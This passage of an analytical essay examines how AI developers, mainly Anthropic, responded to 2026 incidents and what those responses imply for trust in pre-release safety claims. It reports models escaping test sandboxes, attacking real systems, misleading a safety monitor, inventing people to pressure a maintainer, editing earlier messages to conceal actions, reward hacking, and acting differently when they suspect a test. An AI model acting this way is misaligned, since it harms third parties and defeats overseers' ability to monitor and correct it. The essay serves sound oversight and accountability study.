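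| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag test | Attempted escape, September test | Used outside items, November test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | – | – | 3.1% |

Anthropic warns against taking the capture-the-flag rates at face value. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create such conditions. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm, it had first correctly stated that the environment was fake, which makes the behaviour harder to judge. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as a simulation may be harmless, but Mythos 5 had made the same claim just as readily when it was wrong.

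The newer models also look good mainly because they are compared with Mythos 5, which did very badly. Their capture-the-flag rates are no lower than that of Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs. A rate of about 30 per cent in this simulation is therefore not evidence that a model would have behaved safely in the original tests.

The sandbox results also need careful reading. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its own chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in September's test, but it used items outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of November's scenarios. The tests differ, and most of the November scenarios could only be solved by escaping. Even so, the November result shows that Mythos 5.1 does not always stay in its sandbox, despite its September result.

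Mythos 5.2 did far better, but it and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The suspicion could distort a score in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or attack freely because it thinks nothing is real.

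Results were equally uneven when Anthropic replayed the original transcripts with Opus 5. The model declined to take the next step every time it was put in Mythos 5's position, but almost never when it was put in the research model's position just before the attack on its neighbours.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A mild form, in which a model argues its way around a rule, appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for the models Anthropic examined. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training wasn't steadily rewarding the behaviour.

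Behaviour closer to the incident was much rarer. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or program was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning in effect that it was in a sandbox. Many of these tasks were broken and had no legitimate solution. The websites were in fact simulated, so the model could have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

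Anthropic identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without early forms of exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. One such exercise made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without the exercises scored about as well as Mythos Preview on alignment tests and slightly worse than the other version, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

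Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. As with OpenAI's decision to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, people's preference for a model outweighed a weak warning. The warning was weaker in Anthropic's case, and the test scores gave its staff little reason to expect what happened.

Unlike OpenAI in its posts on GPT-4o, Anthropic backed up its explanation with an experiment. It trained another copy of Mythos 5 from a midpoint in the model's training, using a wider range of these exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but weaker evidence about the original decision, because the rejected version of Mythos 5 had only a few early exercises, fewer than the new copy.

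### A model trained on flawed tasks

Another possible cause is reward hacking, which Anthropic had been trying to prevent for months before the incidents. In February 2026 it rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

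To find out how such tasks can affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models did so in any run.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to attack other people's systems, which supports OpenAI's diagnosis of its own agents. It provides less evidence about Mythos 5. If reward hacking had damaged Mythos 5 in the same way, one might expect at least a few attacks in the Hugging Face simulation, but there were none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models in the sandbox tests, but says this is unconfirmed.

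### Changes to the tests and the models

Anthropic first repaired the test environments. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and built a classifier that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. Testing partners must now check that the sandbox is sealed before every test and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

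Stating the limits clearly takes little effort and should help, but the experiment with reminders suggests that a model can drift from an instruction within a few turns. A 30-hour test would need another safeguard in addition to a prompt written at the start, which is a good argument for the classifier.

These changes are to the deployment layer, or its equivalent in a laboratory. Anthropic also changed its training. It paused riskier training tasks for several weeks and added exercises about limits. It also made the simulations of the incidents a standard part of its pre-release tests.

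Safeguards on ordinary customers' use were stronger than those in the test environments. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's actions in each of the three incidents the company studied in depth, and a single flag can end a session. Removing Mythos 5's reasoning from the input of the monitor it had misled also raised the share of the model's actions that the monitor flagged from about 1 per cent to about half.

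### The misalignment rating

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it rates the danger from "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in the report published on 14 August, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The incidents do not appear to have caused the change, because the August report covers the period up to 15 July and Anthropic only began the search that uncovered them on 23 July. Anthropic also acknowledged that the evidence could still support "very low", so no single finding seems to have made the change necessary.

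The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with it but complained that Anthropic's decisions in borderline cases are ultimately "a function of vibes".

A steady rating can be consistent with the September admissions because, like OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, it doesn't measure dispositions alone. Anthropic's rating was "low" when its models included Mythos 5 and is still "low" with Mythos 5.2, although the two models behaved very differently in the November sandbox test.

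### The UK institute's test

Anthropic's September assessment left out a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave agents internet access on purpose, so that they could find their own tools, and ran one cyber exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. Shivam reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's Sol.

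In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Anthropic had promised to study these transcripts, and on 23 October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report by the institute. Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. When restarted from one point in the transcript, it began the attack on the project in 83 per cent of reruns, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari. The exercise can't easily explain a difference that large, because all four models faced the same situation.

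The institute's findings weaken some of the reassurance from September. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 mostly stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In the institute's experiments, the model often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and after acknowledging that it could do harm. The two exercises differed, and permission to use the internet may have made Mythos 5 more likely to continue in the institute's experiments. Even so, telling the model the facts clearly does not reliably stop it.

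Anthropic had also reported in September that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. That remains its finding for the four earlier incidents. In the institute's test, however, the agent edited its earlier messages after someone pointed them out, and considered starting again under a new identity.

### Late discovery and self-assessment

Critics of Anthropic have focused on how long it took to notice the incidents. The earliest of the three reported in July happened in April, and the fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, making the same point: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."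 They also quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said many security specialists would consider the failure "sloppy".

Anthropic largely accepts this. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, also missed a batch of runs that had internet access. On 2 September, Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later the company announced a fourth.

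Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious. Relying on Claude to check Claude is a concern because one Claude model has already persuaded a monitor to change its judgment. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number for judging a search of that size.

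Casar also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust, because it assured him that its production safeguards would have prevented the incidents but withheld the logs needed to test this claim. Anthropic partly addressed this complaint with its September assessment, publishing the whole Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its experiments. Outsiders can now give other models the same evidence and see how they interpret it, but they still need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the experiments on Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

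METR has taken on two outside reviews, on very different terms. In one, published on 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed how Anthropic's August risk report handled misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review of this type can establish whether Anthropic's argument follows from the evidence it cites, but not whether that evidence is complete.

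METR's investigation of the four incidents can go further because Anthropic has agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement, announced on 9 September, runs for an initial eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from the investigation and concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by mid-November.

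## What each response implies for pre-release conclusions

Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had missed the severity of Claude's misalignment. This matters for models other than the ones that broke in, because the company had also relied on its audits when it released those. Whether an incident with one model should reduce confidence in claims about another depends on a six-step argument, and most of the responses described so far address only one or two of the steps.

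### From one incident to other models

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before release, the developer claimed that the trained model had a certain tendency under stated conditions.
2. The incident happened under those conditions.
3. The model's weights help to explain the behaviour, and its instructions and surroundings don't explain it by themselves.
4. The claim was therefore false or too strong.
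5. The tests behind that claim also support claims about other models.
6. Those other claims therefore lose some of their support.

Suppose Heron 2, the invented coding agent, deletes files in ordinary sessions twenty times as often as its developer claimed, while other agents with the same prompt and tasks delete almost nothing. The first three steps then hold, and the developer's claim is wrong. If the developer approved Heron 3 because it passed the same tests in the same artificial folders, that result is now weaker evidence that Heron 3 is careful with files, though it may still be.

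The table shows where each kind of response meets the argument.

| Response | Cases | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the product | Microsoft capped Bing's chats, Google paused Gemini's images of people, and X limited Grok's image editing | Leaves step 3 open |
| Blame unusual use | Microsoft said people had crafted the Copilot prompts to get around its safeguards | Denies step 2 |
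| Call the event isolated | Google said this of Gemini's "Please die" message | Denies step 4, since one rare reply need not contradict a claim about a tendency |
| Blame an instruction or code | xAI said the cause of Grok's July posts was independent of the model | Denies step 3 |
| Change the training, or promise to | Meta trained its chatbots to avoid romance with teenagers, xAI promised to fix Grok 4, and OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins | Accepts step 3, at least by implication, and leaves step 4 open |
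| Roll back the model and fault the tests | OpenAI did both after GPT-4o's flattery | Accepts step 3 and supplies the evidence for steps 5 and 6 |
| Explain the training but leave the system card alone | OpenAI had not amended the GPT-5.6 claims by 25 August, the day before it published its diagnosis | Accepts step 3 for the agents and leaves step 4 open for GPT-5.6 |
| Revise the claim | Anthropic changed its view of how severe its models' faults could be | Accepts steps 3 and 4, and much of step 5 |

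For Microsoft, Google and xAI, the argument stops at step 1, because they had published no specific claim that these incidents could contradict. They deserve no credit for this, since counting refuted claims would favour the vaguest developers. Each company must still have had some private reason to think its product was ready. An incident also weakens confidence in the company's internal checks, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing what those checks were.

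### If the claim covered the whole product

A developer can object to step 2 by pointing out that the developer's claim was about the finished product and that the incident involved something else. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise by writing deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context in which people use it.

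One example is a pair of medical products built on the same weights. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one product returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the weights alone could distinguish the two products. By the same reasoning, bad behaviour by a model without its usual safeguards doesn't refute a claim about the product that includes them.

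This is a fair defence for some of the 2026 incidents, because the Claude and GPT-5.6 agents in the cyber tests ran without the classifiers that customers get. But a developer that relies on this defence has to accept two consequences.

If a developer revises an alignment claim to cover the product rather than the bare model, results from the bare model no longer suffice to support it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers should tie each alignment claim to the level at which they collected the evidence. A developer can't cite tests of the bare model as reassurance at launch and then, after an incident, say that only the product counts.

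The other is that the developer can no longer excuse an incident by blaming the prompt, because the prompt is part of the product. Suppose xAI had claimed that Grok, as it runs on X, would not praise Hitler. The July posts would have refuted that claim whichever line of code caused them, and step 3 would have been unnecessary. xAI could legitimately reply that it had meant only the product as it stood on the day of the claim, but then the claim would stop applying at the next edit, and xAI edits Grok's instructions often.

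### If every disposition needs a trigger

A harmful reply always has causes in both the model's input and its weights. Step 3 can therefore look arbitrary, especially when the harmful replies stop as soon as the developer deletes an instruction.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) take this point further in *Deviant Machines*, which applies theories from criminology to 18 incidents involving AI agents. One is the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people who are pushed towards a goal but denied legitimate means of reaching it will find other means. In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, agents likewise found the permitted route blocked and took another. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that such conduct comes from failures to enforce limits across a whole system of people and machines, "rather than from an inherent property of the agent".

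Their account explains why so many of these incidents began with a broken or impossible task, and it suggests useful remedies, such as giving agents a permitted way to stop. It is much weaker at explaining why some agents stayed within bounds in the same setting. In the UK institute's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, while the other six models did so in only one of their 79 combined runs. All seven models faced the same blocked routes, so the difference must come mostly from the models.

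The same instruction can also affect models very differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models four kinds of scaffolding. Trained coders then graded 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffolding had produced them. A prompt that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top score for doing so, but had no measurable effect on another. This suggests that a harmful instruction could also affect one model and not another.

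Step 3 still holds despite the objection if we read it as requiring only that a model with different weights would probably have behaved better in the same situation. The weights don't have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

Showing this requires more than a record of what happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted, and they claim support for a cause only where the evidence can rule out rival explanations. Anthropic's reruns with altered clues come close to that standard. For Bing, Gemini and most of the Grok incidents, the public has transcripts and company statements but no comparable experiment, so step 3 remains unresolved.

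### If the tests have improved

Developers rarely use the same tests to approve two generations of models. After an incident, they usually add a test for whatever went wrong, and they can then object to step 5 by arguing that the next model passed a better set of tests.

This objection is strong when the developer runs the new test on the old model and the old model fails. Anthropic did this with its simulated hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 did very badly. That result shows the test can detect the fault, so a better result from a later model is some evidence of improvement. Passing a new test that the old, misbehaving model would also have passed is very little evidence of improvement.

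Even a good new test fills only one gap. GPT-4o's flattery showed that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and that its way of choosing tests could overlook an obvious fault. Adding a sycophancy test fixes the first problem. It will be clear that OpenAI has fixed the second only when its tests catch a fault that nobody had already complained about.

Different tests can also have the same gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. A model that passed all eleven could still present its mistakes in a way that makes them almost impossible for users to detect.

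A newer test does not always cover more. Chatbot Arena, in which people compare two models' answers, addressed four of the audit's eight aspects of interaction, though only partially. Its descendant Arena-Hard, built by filtering prompts from Chatbot Arena, addressed one. Filtering for difficulty may well have made Arena-Hard better at ranking models by skill, but it provides less evidence than Chatbot Arena about how models deal with users.

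Old models also stay on sale after the tests improve. A company that writes a better test for its next release should still tell customers of its current model whether that model passes, which it can find out by running the test on that model too.

### What a developer's silence is worth

After an incident, a developer often leaves its pre-release alignment claim unchanged. This is reassuring only to the extent that the developer would have revised the claim if it were false.

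Let p be the chance, after the incident but before the developer responds, that the claim still holds. Let r be the chance that the developer would revise the claim if it were false, and assume for now that it never withdraws a true one. The chance that the claim holds, given that the developer hasn't revised it, is then:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

For example, if p is 0.7, then 70 of 100 claims are true and 30 are false. A developer with an r of 0.8 withdraws 24 of the false claims and leaves six, so 70 of the remaining 76 claims, or 92 per cent, are true. A developer with an r of 0.1 withdraws three and leaves 27, so 72 per cent of the remaining 97 claims are true, hardly more than the initial 70 per cent.

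Readers can therefore learn a lot from the first developer's silence but almost nothing from the same silence by the second. If they don't know which kind of developer they are dealing with, their confidence should fall somewhere in between. They should also consider how much time has passed, because no developer can revise a claim before it has investigated. Anthropic published its full assessment nearly six weeks after it first disclosed the break-ins, so its silence on the models' reasoning in the first week would have meant very little.

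A developer can have a low r because it doesn't discover that its claims are false or because it doesn't publish what it discovers. A developer that discovers half of its false claims and publishes a fifth of those discoveries has an r of 0.1, as does one that discovers a tenth and publishes every discovery. Although the second developer is more honest, its silence is no better evidence that a claim is true.

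*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows why this ambiguity protects firms. If buyers knew that every firm had measured its product's risk, they would assume the worst of any firm that stayed silent. Firms with slightly better news would then disclose it to set themselves apart, and this would repeat until nearly all had disclosed, a process economists call unravelling. In the paper's model, measuring the risk costs money and buyers can't see whether a firm has done it, so a silent firm may not know its product's risk. Silence still makes buyers somewhat suspicious, but not enough to make firms disclose bad news.

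In the model, firms publish bad news only if it is better than what buyers would infer from silence. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted more in 2026 than the model might suggest, but it leaves out the chance that somebody else will reveal the facts. Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The assumption that developers never withdraw true claims is also too generous. A nervous developer might retract an accurate figure to placate critics or lawyers. If it withdraws one true claim in ten and r is 0.8, it leaves 63 true claims and six false ones, so a claim it hasn't withdrawn still has a 91 per cent chance of being true. A withdrawal becomes weaker evidence that a claim was false, because seven of the 31 withdrawn claims were true.

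If r is also 0.1, the developer withdraws true and false claims equally often. A claim then has a 70 per cent chance of being true whether the developer withdraws it or leaves it alone, so readers learn nothing from the decision. They can learn from a developer's behaviour only if it withdraws false claims at a different rate from true ones.

### Cheap talk

A sceptic could say that this gives too much weight to companies' statements, which may be what economists call "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that listeners can't verify. A company might announce a revision because it is fashionable to appear contrite, admit a small fault to distract from a larger one, or blame the model's character when the real problem was a manager's decision to release it.

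A developer risks nothing by making a vague revision such as "We have learned a great deal about our model's limitations", which can't be wrong. If the developer instead publishes a corrected rate and the conditions under which it applies, other people can test it and customers can act on it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms can make their disclosures credible, and suggest publishing test results that a reputable independent body has confirmed. Anthropic partly did this by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript.

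A specific admission can also create legal risk. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and a company that writes "our earlier claim was wrong" gives its opponents in such a case a statement to use against it. That risk makes vanity a less likely motive for the admission, though it doesn't show that the admission is true.

Even an insincere revision has some value if the old claim was false. Customers who relied on the deletion rate first reported for Heron now have a reason to back up their files.

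### The penalty for disclosure

A more serious objection is that judging developers by their revisions punishes those that disclose. Anthropic's critics could quote its admissions against it at length, but they had far less to quote from companies that said only that their problem was fixed.

Firms have an incentive to keep quiet about incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns that firms trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. It reports evidence from cyber insurance that firms hide the findings of their investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect better of AI firms.

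Readers can use the calculation about silence to avoid adding to the penalty. A revision counts against the revised claim, but it is also evidence that the developer has a high r, which should make its other claims more credible. Similarly, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses whether developers disclose major security incidents and misuse, rather than how many they had. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who describe how they use their own models can earn more trust than those who reveal nothing, though it acknowledges that developers may have legitimate concerns about disclosure.

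But most customers, journalists and jurors won't reason this way. Requiring all firms to disclose would remove the advantage of silence, but a firm that must publish whatever it finds has less reason to look. Polinsky and Shavell show that this loss of information can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society, even though firms then hide their bad news. They note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also require disclosure.

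Regulators can't do that perfectly, but they can require some investigation. The European code attempts this by requiring a root cause analysis after a serious incident, which is more promising than only requiring a company to report what it already knows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests relying less on the developer. It recommends legal protection for outsiders who test models and a system for reporting harm after release, so that the public could learn about problems a company doesn't disclose.

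Anonymous reporting is a weaker substitute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours it because firms would share more if nobody could trace the report to them, and engineers elsewhere could still learn from the general pattern. But a report that doesn't name the model is no use to a customer who wants to know whether a particular system card is still accurate.

### Unequal investigation

Developers that search harder for errors in their own claims find more of them. Suppose one developer has made 20 false claims about its models, and finds and corrects ten. Another has made 40, and finds and corrects four. A reader who takes fewer corrections as a sign of reliability will prefer the second developer, even though it made twice as many false claims and left 36 of them uncorrected.

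The public record of AI incidents is biased toward those that someone looked for and disclosed. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their own cases have this bias, so they don't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave. Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the record for 2026 partly because they searched their own logs and published what they found. Another developer may be missing from the record because its agents behaved well or because nobody looked for incidents.

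This objection rules out ranking developers by their incident counts, but incidents can still disprove an individual developer's claim. If Heron deletes files twenty times as often as its developer promised, the promise is wrong, even if a rival that searched less would never have noticed the same fault. To compare developers, outsiders need to apply equal effort to each of them, as the UK institute did when it put seven models through the same exercise. Without such a comparison, a developer can still report how much it searched as well as what it found. "No incidents in 10 million agent transcripts" is more informative than "no known incidents", provided the developer has also shown that its search can find incidents it already knows about.

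### The claim, the tests and the developer

When people say a company has lost credibility after an incident, they may mean a claim it made, the tests behind that claim or the company itself. One of these can become less credible while another becomes more credible.

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be one that withdraws 80 per cent of its false claims or one that withdraws 10 per cent, and that neither type withdraws true claims. If p, the probability that the claim is true before the developer responds to an incident, is 0.7, the developer's silence would raise that probability to 81 per cent. If the developer withdraws the claim instead, the reader should be about 89 per cent confident that it is the first type, because that type would withdraw the claim in 24 cases out of 100 and the second type in only three.

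The claim no longer stands, but this developer's silence after a future incident would be stronger evidence that the claim in question holds. If a similar incident later raises doubts about another of its claims, and p is again 0.7, silence would now imply an 89 per cent chance that the claim holds, up from 81 per cent.

That improvement assumes that the tests behind the second claim are as good as the reader had thought. If the first revision showed that the developer's tests were poor, and both claims relied on them, p should be lower. At p = 0.5, the chance given silence is only 78 per cent, slightly lower than before the developer admitted anything. Readers can therefore come to trust a company more because it was honest, yet have less confidence in its models.

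These numbers are invented, and no AI developer has a long enough record for anyone to estimate its r with much precision. They are still a useful check on two common but mistaken reactions to Anthropic's September assessment, which are to conclude from the company's candour that its current models are safe and to dismiss everything it publishes because of the models' failures.

### What restores trust

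Psychology experiments on how people respond to apologies, excuses and denials suggest that regaining an audience's trust is quite different from giving it good evidence.

In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) asked 189 students to play a manager deciding whether to hire an accountant who had misfiled a tax return in a previous job. The error was a matter of competence in some versions of the videotaped scenario and of integrity in others. The accountant always apologised, but either accepted the blame or put it on someone or something else. Accepting the blame repaired trust better than shifting it when competence was at issue, but worse when integrity was.

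*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports two earlier studies that found a similar pattern for denials. People regained more trust when they apologised for failures of competence but denied failures of integrity. The proposed explanation is that others forgive a single poor performance because they assume a competent person can have a bad day, but see one dishonest act as a sign of dishonest character because they assume an honest person never cheats.

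If these results carry over to companies, a developer has a reason to present an incident as a technical mistake and accept the blame for it. OpenAI did this when it admitted that its tests had missed GPT-4o's flattery. When people suspect the developer's motives, as they did when Grok's instructions shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, the developer would instead have a reason to blame someone else, and xAI blamed an employee. Both explanations may be true, but each would help the company's public relations about as much if it were false, so we can't judge from the audience's reaction whether it is true.

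The rules of thumb behind these reactions also work badly for language models, because a vile reply can be a rare accident and one good answer is weak evidence that the system is reliable.

In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) tested how people reacted to a company accused of corruption. They expected denial to backfire when the evidence was strong. Instead, denial did more than apology to restore the company's reputation for integrity and benevolence, and it did as well as apology on perceived ability and people's willingness to trust the company. A developer that cared only about early press coverage might reasonably conclude that it should deny any fault.

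The experiment measured only short-term reactions, and corruption is a poor match for a chatbot's misbehaviour, which usually looks more like an accident. Fuoli and colleagues note that most earlier experiments on corporate crises found apology more effective than denial, and that many of those crises were accidents. The advice for an AI company therefore depends on whether its audience sees incompetence or bad faith, and people will disagree about that after an incident such as the Hugging Face attack.

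*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found, in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, that saying one could not or would not confirm or deny an accusation was a poor way to restore trust, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. Yet in the first days after an incident, "we don't know yet" is often a developer's most accurate answer. Anthropic would have been right to say it in July about Claude's break-ins.

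However, later evidence can affect how much trust is regained. In the 2004 studies by Kim and colleagues, people who had apologised regained more trust when later evidence showed they were guilty, and people who had denied the accusation regained more when it showed they were innocent. Developers therefore have more reason to answer accurately if they expect someone to rerun the model and publish the results.
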